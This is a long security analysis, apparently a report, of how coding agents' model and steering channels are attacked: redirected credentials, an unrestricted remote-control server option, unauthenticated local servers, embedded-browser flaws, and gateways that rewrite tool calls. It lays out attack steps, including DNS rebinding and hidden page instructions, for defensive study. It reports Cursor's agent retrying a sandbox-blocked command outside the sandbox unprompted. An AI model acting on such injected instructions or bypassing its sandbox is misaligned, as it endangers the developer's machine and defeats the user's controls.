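The flaw undermines one of the main reasons for having a gateway, which is to keep a developer's stolen credential from exposing the company's provider key. An attacker could have redirected one developer's agent, collected the gateway credential, and used it to obtain the provider key that the whole company shares. No report describes such an attack, but each step was possible on an unpatched gateway that the attacker could reach.

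The official severity is 6.5 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs an account on the gateway. Crosley reports that LiteLLM began releasing fixed versions on 9 August 2026 and published its advisory on 26 August. The fixes cover nine release lines, from 1.88.6 to 1.96.2.

A longer list of forbidden options would close the known gaps but, like Codex's list of ignored keys, would miss new options until someone added them. A safer design would store the credential with its permitted hosts and check the final destination just before sending, regardless of which option had changed the address. The same check would have stopped the redirected credential in Docker's case, where the right list already existed.

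### Deleting a key and revoking it

Binding does not protect a key that an attacker steals from storage. The makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also run an online platform called OpenCode Console, where some users store their API keys for model providers. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode announced that attackers had broken into an older system the night before. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, and developers complained of unauthorised charges on their AI accounts. Poireault's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini keys as at risk.

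OpenCode's co-founder Dax Raad said the agent wasn't affected, because keys that developers use in the local program never reach the company. OpenCode called the incident part of a "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Some sceptics argued that it was an ordinary breach and that the link to distillation was unproven. TechCrunch reported that OpenCode hadn't explained how the attackers got in or how it stored the keys.

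After such a breach, deleting the key from Console removes only one copy, and the attacker's copy still works. The user has to revoke the key at the provider, which then rejects every copy. OpenCode told affected users to revoke and replace their keys directly with the providers. Users also need to revoke the key after a redirect, because removing the address from the settings file, logging out of the tool or deleting the key from Docker's store may leave the stolen copy valid.

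Revoking a key also cuts off every other program that uses it, which tempts people to wait for proof of misuse. Backslash Security advises against waiting, because the developer sees nothing on screen when a credential is redirected. It also recommends checking that the revocation has taken effect, which a developer can do by confirming that the provider rejects the old key. Using a separate key for each tool makes revocation much less disruptive, since only one tool then needs a new key.

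## Remote control sessions and approved-host lists

A stolen provider key lets an attacker use the developer's account from another computer, but an attacker who takes over the steering channel can use the agent itself, with the files, tools and logins on the developer's machine, without needing any key. The channel's security depends on who can connect to a session and which servers the agent accepts.

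### A Remote Control session from start to finish

Anthropic announced Remote Control on 24 February 2026, as *Claude Code Remote Control Keeps Your Agent Local* reported. The developer starts it in the terminal, the desktop app or the VS Code extension. Claude Code displays a URL and can show a QR code, and either one opens the session on a phone or in a browser. The session also appears by name in the apps where the developer is signed in. Access depends on being signed in to the right account, so the URL and QR code seem to be shortcuts to the session more than secrets that grant access to it.

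A remote control session requires a full claude.ai login on the machine running the agent. API keys don't work, and neither do automation tokens, which Anthropic says can only make model requests. An attacker who steals an automation token through a redirect therefore can't use it to open a remote session, which is a better reason to use these tokens in builds than the one drawn from Backslash Security's replay test.

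Claude Code's outbound connection to Anthropic's servers uses several short-lived credentials that each serve one purpose and expire separately. Anthropic stores the transcript while the connection lasts to keep the devices in sync. Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that the transcript includes tool activity, which can contain code and file contents. Organisations with a zero-retention agreement can't turn on remote control.

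A prompt typed on the phone reaches the agent much as one typed at the keyboard would. One exception is a line that starts with an exclamation mark. In the terminal it runs as a shell command, but from the phone it goes to the model as an ordinary message.

When a tool call needs approval, the prompt appears on the connected device and stays open until someone answers. Most other dialogs close after five minutes and take no action. The phone can also change the permission mode. In April 2026, Anthropic listed three modes for these sessions: asking for permission, accepting edits automatically, and planning. According to Soldani, who checked Anthropic's documentation in November, the Claude app doesn't offer the mode that skips nearly all checks. He also advises against approving sensitive commands or large changes on a small screen. This seems right, because people readily approve prompts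 even on a large screen.

The developer can disconnect the phone and keep working locally. Stopping the Claude Code process takes the session offline but may not end it. If Claude Code was running as a server for several sessions, restarting it in the same folder within about four hours brings them back. An organisation can also withdraw permission for remote control, which disconnects running sessions. They may not disconnect immediately, because an open session fetches the organisation's policy only about once an hour.

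A repository can't turn on remote control. Claude Code can connect every new session automatically, but it ignores a project file that enables this setting and obeys one that disables it. Claude Code has no such rule for the base URL.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI brought Codex to the ChatGPT mobile app on 14 May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026). OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes a setup similar to Anthropic's. The user scans a QR code shown by the Codex app, confirms that both devices use the same account and workspace, and completes any extra sign-in step the account requires. The phone then sends prompts and approvals through OpenAI's relay, and commands run on the connected computer under its usual sandbox.

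In May this worked only with a Mac as the host. Müller (2026) reports in *Using a local Codex App Server from ChatGPT and the terminal* that OpenAI had also documented Windows hosts by late October. He also describes an expiring pairing code that Codex generates on request for other clients.

When a user hands a session to their phone, Cursor moves the agent loop to its own cloud, while file edits and commands still run on the user's computer. The connection to that computer therefore carries tool calls as well as the results of the user's instructions, and the cloud end has the powers of both control channels. Cursor says it ties each session to the user's account and machine and rejects requests for agents the user doesn't own.

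| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the phone connects | URL, QR code or session list, with the same account | QR code, with the same account and workspace | The app's inbox, with the same account |
| Where the agent loop runs | The developer's machine | The connected computer | Cursor's cloud |
| Extra check on the person or device | Trusted Devices, if turned on | Multi-factor login, single sign-on or passkey, if required | Single sign-on, if required |
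| Documentation as of | November 2026 | May and October 2026 | October 2026 |

Claude Code also has a research preview called channels, which lets a chat service such as Telegram or Discord push messages into a running session. The user approves a list of senders. Soldani warns that if a channel forwards permission prompts, anyone on its list can approve tool calls. Someone who steals an approved sender's Telegram account could then approve a command on the developer's computer, even if the developer's Anthropic account is well protected.

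### Why local approval doesn't help

If an attacker redirects the model channel of a session in Manual mode, the attacker's server can return a harmful tool call, but Claude Code still asks the developer before running it. The developer may review the call poorly, but the decision to run it is still made by someone other than the attacker.

If the attacker controls the other end of the steering channel instead, the approval request goes to the attacker. Holmwood found that his own server could approve every tool call automatically. It could also switch the session into the mode that skips nearly all checks, though he notes that this only reduced the number of messages, since the server was already approving everything. The limited menu in the Claude app restricts people who use the app, but it didn't restrict another server connected to the same program.

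In this respect the steering channel gives more direct control than the model channel, although the attacker still has to get a real model to produce the tool call. That is probably a modest obstacle, because reading files, running commands and installing packages are a coding agent's normal work, so requests for them needn't look suspicious. Holmwood's server also supplied the model's standing instructions at the start of the session, so it could present a harmful task as routine.

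Fixed rules on the machine are more useful here than prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that denies a tool or command applies in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all checks. A company can put such rules in managed settings. However, the rules block only what they list, and an attacker who can choose among many commands may find one they omit.

### The option that accepted any server

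Origin published Holmwood's findings on 1 April 2026. He had noticed that when Claude Code runs as a server for remote sessions, it starts a separate process for each session and passes that process the server's address through an undocumented launch option. The other ways of starting Remote Control didn't use this option, and he presumed that their addresses were built in.

The option accepted any address, including unencrypted ones. Claude Code didn't check the host against an approved list or require the server to prove any connection to Anthropic. For encrypted addresses, it validated the certificate in the usual way, but an attacker could pass this check with a certificate for their own domain.

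The evidence for this is strong. Holmwood worked from the compiled Windows program and built a server that controlled a real copy of Claude Code. He then checked his reading against the original source code, which had become available through a published Claude Code package on 30 March.

To use the option, an attacker needed a foothold on the victim's machine that let them influence how Claude Code was launched. The option was present in every copy of Claude Code, so users were exposed even if they hadn't turned on Remote Control, their plan didn't include it, or their company had left it off for all staff.

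Anthropic closed the report because the attack required running code locally. This is the argument from prior control again, and here too it is weaker when the attacker can change only the launch options, because the option let such an attacker control the agent.

By 7 May, Anthropic had changed the behaviour anyway. Kaplan reported that newer versions check the host against a fixed list of Anthropic's domains and require TLS. When he pointed the option at his own machine, Claude Code rejected the host as unapproved and stopped with an error. Kaplan wrote that this only sort of mitigated the problem. Someone who controls the machine can still bypass a check inside the client.

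The change still protects against a mistaken address and against an attacker who can alter only that option. Users of the official feature lost nothing, because their sessions never needed another host. The model endpoint is harder to restrict, since many users need a custom address.

### What each check proves

An approved-host list answers only one question about a connection. A remote session depends on several others.

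| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | The agent will use an encrypted connection | Who runs the server |
| Host name | The address names an approved host | Whether the server that answers is really that host |
| Certificate | The server can prove its right to that name | Whether the name is the one the user wanted, and which customer is connected through it |
| Account | The agent and the device are signed in to the same account | Whether the account's owner is holding the device |
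| Session | The message belongs to this session | Whether the user meant to send it |

The first three checks depend on one another. If the agent accepted an approved host over an unencrypted connection, someone on the network could impersonate that host. Without the host list, the agent would accept an attacker's own domain if it had a valid certificate. Anthropic now requires both TLS and an approved host, which prevents both attacks.

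Even then, the agent has verified only that it is connected to Anthropic, whose servers relay sessions for many customers. The account check prevents one customer from controlling another's agent. Anthropic's servers must enforce this check, so it can work even when someone has modified the client.

A stolen phone that is still signed in passes every check in the table. Anthropic addresses this with Trusted Devices, a beta feature that is off by default. It lets a device view or steer a session only if the user has enrolled the device and signed in within the last 18 hours. The user can renew the sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. For each enrolled device, Anthropic stores a public key and basic details such as its name, platform and enrolment time. The public key suggests that the device authenticates with a private key, as in DPoP. If so, a copied login token shouldn't be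 enough to steer a session. Existing sessions continue without the device requirement until they end, so an organisation that turns the feature on should restart them.

The session check matters most to people who run several agents. A developer could approve the intended command in the wrong repository, even if every connection is authenticated. Soldani recommends giving sessions clear names and confirming the machine, repository, branch and account before approving anything.

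### Developers who build their own interfaces

Holmwood thought the option was unnecessary because the other forms of Remote Control worked without it. Removing it would have left no address there for an attacker to change, but Anthropic would have needed another way to start sessions in server mode.

But The Vibe Company had found the same hidden option and used it to build The Companion, a browser interface for Claude Code. The Companion let people manage several sessions and approve tool calls from a browser or phone, using their existing Claude subscription. SourcePulse's *companion by The-Vibe-Company* listed about 2,300 GitHub stars (bookmarks) for the project three months after it began. OSTechNix warned that The Companion would stop working if Anthropic removed the option.

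The host list probably had the same effect. The Companion's server ran on the user's own computer, and Kaplan's test shows that newer versions reject that address. For these developers, a fixed host is hardly different from removal, but it lets Anthropic keep server mode as it was.

Mutual authentication could allow the server to be on any host. The user would pair the agent with a chosen server, each side would record the other's key, and both would prove possession of their keys at every connection. However, an attacker who can choose the address at launch could also supply the matching key. The agent would therefore need to accept only pairings the user had already approved, and store that approval where a launch option couldn't replace it.

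Existing products show that people want this kind of choice. HAPI, an open-source interface for several agents, pairs a phone by QR code and encrypts traffic from the phone to the developer's machine, so its relay shouldn't be able to read or alter a prompt. Users can also host the connection themselves. Sesh's *Remote control for every coding agent* describes a single app with encrypted connections to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Because the app works with agents from four vendors, a host list maintained by a single vendor doesn't suit it.

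OpenAI documents how developers can connect a client to Codex's local server. Müller describes connecting on the same machine or logging in over SSH, a protocol for secure access to another computer. SSH normally authenticates both sides, because the client checks the remote computer's key and that computer checks the user's key. OpenAI advises against exposing the server directly to a shared or public network.

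The Agent SDK is Anthropic's supported way for a developer's program to show Claude Code's approval requests in any interface, without using an undocumented option. The program starts Claude Code and supplies a function that answers the requests. If nothing approves a tool call that needs permission, Claude Code denies it.

This leaves the author responsible for securing the connection to the phone. ReCursor's *Research Report* (2026), which an AI agent wrote for a project building a mobile interface, found no public API for third-party remote control as of March. It recommended that a custom connection use TLS and expiring session tokens, check where requests come from, and ask the user to approve each remote connection. A small project may well get one of these protections wrong. Still, this arrangement seems better than reopening the hidden option, because only people who install a custom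 interface take on its risks, whereas the unrestricted option was in every copy of Claude Code.

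## Local servers that accept commands for the agent

Claude Code's Remote Control opens no port for incoming connections, but several coding tools run a server on the developer's machine. They need one because the parts of a tool often run as separate programs. For example, Claude Code may run in a terminal while the developer's files are open in an editor. Anthropic's editor extension starts a small server, and Claude Code connects to it to get the list of open files or the text the developer has selected. A tool with a browser interface also needs a server, because a web page can't start programs or read the disk by itself.

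These servers normally listen on a loopback address, such as 127.0.0.1, usually called localhost. Only programs on the same machine can reach that address, but this restriction doesn't identify which program is connecting. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that three popular tools accepted commands from anyone who could connect.

### Who can connect

Any program on the machine, including one run by another user, can normally connect to a loopback port. On a shared development server, a colleague with an ordinary account could reach a tool that someone else is running. If that tool's server executes the commands it receives, they run with the privileges of the person who started the tool.

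A program that already runs as the developer gains much less from access to such a server, because it can already run commands itself, unless it is sandboxed. If a sandbox blocks most of the disk but allows loopback connections, a hostile test script inside it could send commands to an unprotected server outside it, which would run them without the sandbox's restrictions.

Sometimes a server accepts connections from beyond loopback, so anyone on the same office or café network can try to connect. OpenCode has an option that makes its server listen on every network interface and announce itself to nearby computers. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) mentions the same mistake, known as NeighborJack, in some MCP servers.

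The browser matters most because it is a local program that runs code written by strangers. When a web page sends a request to localhost, the connection comes from the developer's browser, so it looks local to the server. An attacker can therefore send requests to the server without an account on the machine if the developer visits a page that runs the attacker's code.

### What a browser lets a page do

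Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port. A page at http://localhost:3000 and a server at http://localhost:4000 have different origins. The same-origin policy, which according to the University of Washington dates from 1995, stops a hostile site in one tab from reading a bank account open in another. A local server can't rely on this policy alone, for three reasons.

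The same-origin policy mainly prevents a page from reading another site's replies. A page can still send many kinds of requests to other origins, and if the request itself starts a program, the attacker doesn't need the reply. For requests that an ordinary web form couldn't send, the browser first checks whether the server accepts them from the page's origin. A server that accepts every origin loses this protection and also lets every page read its replies. The server should compare the Origin header, which the browser sets and the page can't alter, with a short list of allowed origins. Browsers leave this header out of some simple requests, so its absence doesn't prove that the caller is a local program.

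The same-origin policy doesn't restrict WebSocket connections, which stay open and carry messages in both directions. A page on any website can therefore open one to a local port and read what comes back. The browser includes the page's origin in the opening request, but the server has to check it.

DNS rebinding gets around the policy by changing the meaning of a name. DNS is the system that translates host names into numerical addresses. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the technique, which works like this:

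1. The developer opens a page at attacker.example, and DNS gives the attacker's public address.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that attacker.example points to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page's script sends another request to attacker.example. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the local server.
4. The name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the reply as the page's own and lets the script read it.

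The request in step 3 still has attacker.example in its Host header, which contains the hostname from the URL the browser requested. A local server can defeat rebinding by rejecting any Host value other than its own. HTTPS would also defeat it, because the local server has no certificate for attacker.example, but local servers commonly use plain HTTP. The host check doesn't stop an ordinary cross-origin request, which is addressed to localhost and has the right Host header, so a server needs both checks.

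According to OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026), Chrome may ask for the user's permission from version 142 before a website contacts the local network, but Firefox doesn't. Even when Chrome asks, a developer who works with local servers all day might well allow the request.

### Three servers without authentication

Claude Code's editor extensions ran a WebSocket MCP server intended for Claude Code, but the server did not authenticate connections. A web page could therefore connect in place of the agent and call the editor's tools. The server chose its port at random, but Datadog Security Labs explains that a script could try one port after another.

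The damage depended on the editor. GitLab's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, reports that in VS Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor and Windsurf, a web page could read any file. In JetBrains editors, it could get only the current selection, a list of open files and a list of syntax errors.

Datadog Security Labs says the flaw could allow remote command execution if the user simply visits a website. Visiting a website was enough to expose files, as its testers demonstrated from a remote page. But according to the advisory, running code also required the user to have a Jupyter notebook open (a document that mixes text with runnable code) and accept a malicious prompt.

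NVD classifies the flaw as missing origin validation, but Datadog Security Labs compared versions and found that the fix was an access token. The extension now writes the token to a lock file on the developer's disk. Claude Code reads the token from that file and presents it when connecting, which a web page in an ordinary browser can't do.

A web page could directly run commands through MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. Developers use it through a browser interface, which sends requests to a local proxy, and the proxy starts the MCP server under test. Since a local MCP server is a program, asking the proxy to start one is in effect asking it to run a command. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) states that versions below 0.14.1 had no authentication between the interface and the proxy.

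Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, reported the flaw for the security company Oligo, which showed that an attacker could reach the proxy from a malicious website, including by DNS rebinding. The advisory credits Rémy Marot of Tenable, another security company. Tenable counted more than 38,000 downloads of the tool a week. Anthropic received a report on 26 March 2025 and released the fix on 13 June, the same day as the patch for its editor extensions. According to Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596*, the fix added authentication to the proxy. That should also block rebinding, since the attacker's page would still lack the secret needed to authenticate.

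OpenCode had the most direct version of the problem. Every time it launched, it started an HTTP server that could run shell commands, open an interactive terminal and read files. The server required no authentication and allowed browser requests from any origin, so a website could run commands with the developer's permissions without manipulating a model or getting anyone's approval.

The person who reported the flaw confirmed that the attack works from a web page in Firefox. They had emailed the developers on 17 November 2025, following the project's security policy, and had received no reply when the advisory came out in January 2026. The advisory also lists a malicious package on the developer's machine as a possible attacker, but the attack from a website is the stronger reason to take the flaw seriously.

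| Tool and flaw | Affected versions | What a website could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code for VS Code and related editors (CVE-2025-52882) | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 | Read any file; see open files and selections; run code in limited situations | 1.0.24 |
| Claude Code for JetBrains editors (CVE-2025-52882) | 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 | See open files, selections and syntax errors | 0.1.9 |
| MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) | Below 0.14.1 | Run commands | 0.14.1 |
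| OpenCode's local server (CVE-2026-22812) | Below 1.0.216 | Run commands and read files | 1.0.216 |

Updating an extension doesn't replace the copy that is already running. Anthropic's extensions update automatically, but the developer has to restart the editor to run the patched server.

### When a link chooses the server

Checks on incoming connections protect a local server only if the tool's own interface is safe. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) describes a flaw that made OpenCode's web interface unsafe. The interface had a feature for overriding the address of the server it used. A malicious website could abuse that feature to run its own script inside the interface, at OpenCode's localhost origin. The script could then open a terminal through the local server.

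According to BeyondMachines' *OpenCode patches critical RCE flaw in Web UI*, OpenCode's web interface didn't clean the formatted text it displayed, so a script in text from a hostile server could run. Origin and host checks would have accepted the script's requests because they came from OpenCode's own page, and a token wouldn't have helped if the page held it. BeyondMachines advises updating to version 1.1.10, which disables the web interface and its API, and warns against following links from others that point to a port on one's own machine.

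OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in which a link could supply the address of the server to contact. The developer's client then connects to an attacker's server and sends any token it presents there, whereas the usual problem with a loopback server is that an attacker connects to the developer's server. The flaw resembles the base URL problem, except that the address comes from a link rather than a settings file.

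A client can avoid sending its token to the wrong server by ignoring server addresses in links, or by showing the new address and asking the user before it connects. It should also bind each token to its server. Cleaning the displayed text is necessary too, but it wouldn't protect the token.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser, so that the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security published flaws in five of them and called the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains that each vendor had loosened its browser so that the AI could preview local projects or read a tab. The researchers tested whether a page could then break any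 of three normal rules:

- a page can't run commands on the computer
- a local file can't read the user's other files
- only the browser decides what the address bar shows

At least one rule failed in every product. Trail of Bits had found a similar weakness in browsers with built-in agents earlier in the year. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the resulting attacks to ones that web developers spent years learning to prevent.

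Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop broke the rule about local files. If a developer opened an HTML file from a malicious project in the built-in browser, the file's script could read the rest of the disk and send what it found to an attacker. In the researchers' scenario, the developer asks the assistant to set up a project, the assistant offers a link to the file because the project's instructions mention it, and the developer only has to click the link once. On their own machine, the researchers collected SSH keys, access tokens for the npm package registry, and .env files.

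VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to limit a local page to its project folder, but they applied the check only to the page and not to web workers, which are background scripts that the page can start. Codex had no folder limit, and its sandbox covers only its own shell tool.

In Cursor, any page could put text into the box where the developer writes instructions to the agent. In the test, a page showed a harmless-looking button with hidden instructions behind it. The agent turned these into an installation command that needed one press of Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent retried it outside the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to, and the command opened the calculator. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) adds that the attack doesn't work every time, because its success depends on the model.

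GitHub Copilot's browser let a page report a false address, so a copy of a login form could appear under GitHub's name. Copilot gave the agent the same false address, so asking the agent to confirm the site wouldn't have helped.

KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) compares the vendors' responses and reports finding no fix in the VS Code or Codex release notes up to 29 October.

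| Tool | What a page could do | Reported | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read any file, if the user opened it as a local page | 27 July | Not fixed; OpenAI told The Register that it was working on a solution |
| VS Code | The same, through a background script | 10 September | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same, through a background script | 23 July | Anthropic accepted a second company's report; no fix confirmed |
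| Cursor | Write instructions to the agent | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | GitHub fixed it before the researchers reported it | Fixed in 1.1.29, on 13 October |

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever Security's reports, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks whether the user trusts a folder. Anthropic then accepted an equivalent report that Noma Security filed a day later, which makes its first decision hard to defend. Weizman told Zorz that everyone accepts the prompt because an AI tool is unusable otherwise, and that it "provides zero protection to the user". "Zero" is too strong, since a user can still decline. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents.

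Even if trusting a project includes letting its code run, opening a report to view it is a much smaller step. VS Code and Claude Desktop had also set their own limit at the project folder. A trust prompt about that folder doesn't justify letting a page read files outside it.

Until a fix arrives, KIberblick recommends using a regular browser to sign in to websites and to open local pages from strangers, since it restricts those pages much more. Checks on a loopback server can't solve this problem, because the tool itself gives the page its extra access.

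### Which checks stop which attacker

A local server has several ways to decide whether to accept a connection.

| Check | Ordinary web page | Page using DNS rebinding | Another user's program | Program running as the same user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random session token in a private file | Stops it | Stops it, unless the server gives out the token | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Origin check | Stops it if the request has an Origin header | Stops it if the request has an Origin header | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
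| Host check | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Unix socket with owner-only permissions | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Explicit pairing | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it only until it copies a paired client's key |

Origin and host checks work against web pages because the browser sets those headers accurately, but any other program can set them to any value. The checks are easy to add and worth having, but a server that relies on them alone still accepts commands from every account on the machine.

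A random session token works against more attackers, provided that nobody else can read it. The tool creates a new token at each start and stores it in a file that only the user's account can open. Some tools with a browser interface might instead put the token in the page the server sends. A hostile page could then use DNS rebinding to load that page and read the token, so the server also needs the host check. If the server listens on the wider network, the connection must be encrypted too, or someone on that network could copy the token in transit.

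The file-reading flaws described in the EMBRACE research also limit the protection a token gives. A page that can read the whole disk can presumably read a lock file with a token in it. An origin check would allow the server to refuse the connection even if the page had the token.

A Unix socket avoids most of these difficulties. It is a connection point that appears as a file instead of a network port, so the operating system can use file permissions to control who may connect. Web pages can't connect to one, and connecting doesn't involve DNS. Windows has a similar mechanism called named pipes. Either seems the better design for connecting a terminal program to an editor extension, as Claude Code does. Neither would suit MCP Inspector, because its interface is a web page.

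With explicit pairing, the user approves each new client once, perhaps by checking that the client and server show the same short code, and the server remembers that client's key. This suits a phone or a separate application that can't read a token from the developer's disk. It also requires more care from the user, who may approve a request that they didn't start. The request should therefore name the program trying to connect and appear only when the user has chosen to add a client.

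## What an intermediary can read and change

The attacks described so far connect the agent to a party the user didn't choose. A gateway receives all of the agent's requests because the developer chose to use it. Its operator, or anyone who breaks into it, has the same access as an attacker who has redirected the model channel.

### How a gateway comes to hold the conversation

The agent's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider, so the gateway can read everything the two send each other. If the agent has just read a configuration file that contains a database password, the gateway can read the password in the next request. The provider's reply is also unencrypted at the gateway before it reaches the agent.

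*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider cryptographically protects its replies against changes in transit. A tool call travels as plain structured text, which the gateway can edit as easily as read.

Reading and editing traffic cause different kinds of harm. A gateway that only copies traffic breaches confidentiality. It can search each request for anything that looks like a key and store what it finds. Copying doesn't change the traffic, so the developer can't detect it and may learn of it only when someone uses the key.

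A gateway that edits replies compromises their integrity. For example, if a reply instructs the agent to download an installer, the gateway can replace the installer's address with an attacker's. The tool's name and the format of the call stay the same, so the agent does not detect the change. Crosley, citing the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, describes a subtler version. The gateway changes only the name of a software package, replacing it with a near-identical misspelling that the attacker has already registered. The command still installs from the official registry, so a check on the download address would pass. The false package can also remain in the machine's cache and reappear in later sessions.

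When an intermediary alters a command, the altered version appears in the agent's session record. Someone who reads the record may notice the change, but probably after the command has run.

### Several gateways in a row

A gateway can forward requests to another gateway. In an example Crosley takes from the paper, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter, a well-known commercial gateway. OpenRouter then passes them to the company that hosts the model. The reseller, the aggregator, OpenRouter and the hosting company can all read the whole conversation.

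The developer has configured only the reseller's address, so a status screen could show only that address. If the aggregator alters a tool call, the reseller passes it on unknowingly because it has no original to compare it with. The developer therefore needs not only to know and trust the reseller but also to know where it sends the traffic, which the agent's configuration cannot show.

### A test of 428 gateways

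Liu and colleagues tested how often gateways on the open market abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid gateways from shops on Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, the researchers registered an account with each gateway and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks that normally lead to shell commands, package installations and file changes. The researchers ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases as harmless rewriting, possible attacks or confirmed attacks.

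The researchers also exposed planted secrets to the gateways, including AWS credentials and the private key to an Ethereum wallet with a small balance. The AWS credentials had no legitimate use, so any use of one showed that someone had taken it.

| What happened | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call came back with malicious code in it | 1 | 8 |
| The malicious code appeared only under set conditions | 0 | 2 |
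| Someone used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two gateways in the second row are also among the eight in the first. One began tampering only after 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only in Rust or Go projects, and only in sessions that seemed to be on auto-approval, which avoided users who might have seen the command before it ran. A developer who tried either gateway for a few minutes with approval prompts turned on would have found nothing wrong.

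A gateway counts as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controls. A planted AWS credential counts only if someone later used it, so the test would miss a gateway that stored the credential to sell later. The person who used it may not have been the operator of the gateway under test, since a service further along the chain could also have read it. The figure of 17 is best understood as the number of gateways through which a credential demonstrably leaked.

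The wallet held less than $50. The theft of such a small sum suggests an automated search for keys more than a person choosing targets.

### Why nine in 428 is not a rate for all gateways

Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but the sample covers only one part of the market, so it can't show that 2% of all gateways are malicious. Crosley notes that most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that two open-source templates account for most of the free ones, and that the study left out company gateways and invitation-only services. The study didn't test LiteLLM or OpenRouter either.

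ChinaTalk's article on buying cheap Claude tokens describes "transfer stations" that let customers in China pay for models without a VPN or an overseas credit card. These services exist to evade the providers' restrictions, whereas aggregators such as OpenRouter do a technically similar job under open agreements with the providers. An operator who already works outside the rules has less to lose by stealing, while a company that runs a gateway for its own staff has no obvious reason to attack them.

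The paid result is especially uncertain. One of the 28 paid gateways altered replies, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18% even if the gateways had been a random sample. That one case does show that paying for access doesn't guarantee unaltered replies.

The count may also be too low for the gateways in the sample. Liu and colleagues found two hidden conditions, but a gateway could have others that their tests never met, such as a particular hour or a word in the prompt. The study is strong evidence that some gateways on the open market attack their users, but nobody knows how common such attacks are elsewhere.

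### Honest gateways that depend on unsafe services

An honest operator can expose its customers by buying access from someone careless or by using a stolen key. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on this.

In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with gateway operators. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and their traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a gateway operator or someone else had picked up the key, but anyone in the researchers' position could have read what those developers sent.

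In the second, they set up weakly protected decoy relay services on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. According to Crosley, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, many of which were probably routine internet scans. Later, the decoys became part of working relay chains, and other people's coding sessions passed through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, which involved 398 projects or machines.

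The researchers could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In the 401 with auto-approval on, the agent would have run the command without asking, so an attacker would not have needed hidden conditions or a convincing explanation. The researchers kept only summary data and hashes of what they saw.

The 401 sessions make up 91% of the total, far above the quarter of interactive sessions that Anthropic reported for its most permissive mode. The two figures come from different tools and users, and people who use cheap relays may be unusually willing to skip prompts. The 91% is therefore weak evidence about developers in general, but it is alarming for this group because their requests had already reached an insecure server.

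### When an altered tool call arrives, and when it runs

An altered tool call does no harm until the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues first measured whether such calls reach the agent in a valid form. They built a malicious gateway for research and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four agents checked whether the reply was the provider's original. Rewritten commands arrived in a valid form every time, and false package names did 99.6% of the time.

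Crosley quotes the researchers' warning that these are "compatibility measurements, not end-to-end execution rates". A permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped the command.

Fu and colleagues measured whether the agents run the altered calls. They used three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from GitHub projects, and ran each agent in an isolated container. They recorded a normal run, then replayed its replies with one altered at a randomly chosen turn. Because the other replies stayed the same, the researchers could attribute any change in the agent's actions to the altered one.

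The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, adding bugs to the project, stealing private data and installing harmful dependencies. Of these, 277 run a shell command, 74 create a file and 49 edit one. Each comes with an innocent explanation. For example, one that steals credentials is presented as a security audit of the developer's credential files. Testing each call on three tasks gave 1,200 runs per configuration.

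Fu and colleagues inserted the calls in four ways, which they rank by subtlety:

1. The gateway discards the model's reply and sends only the malicious call.
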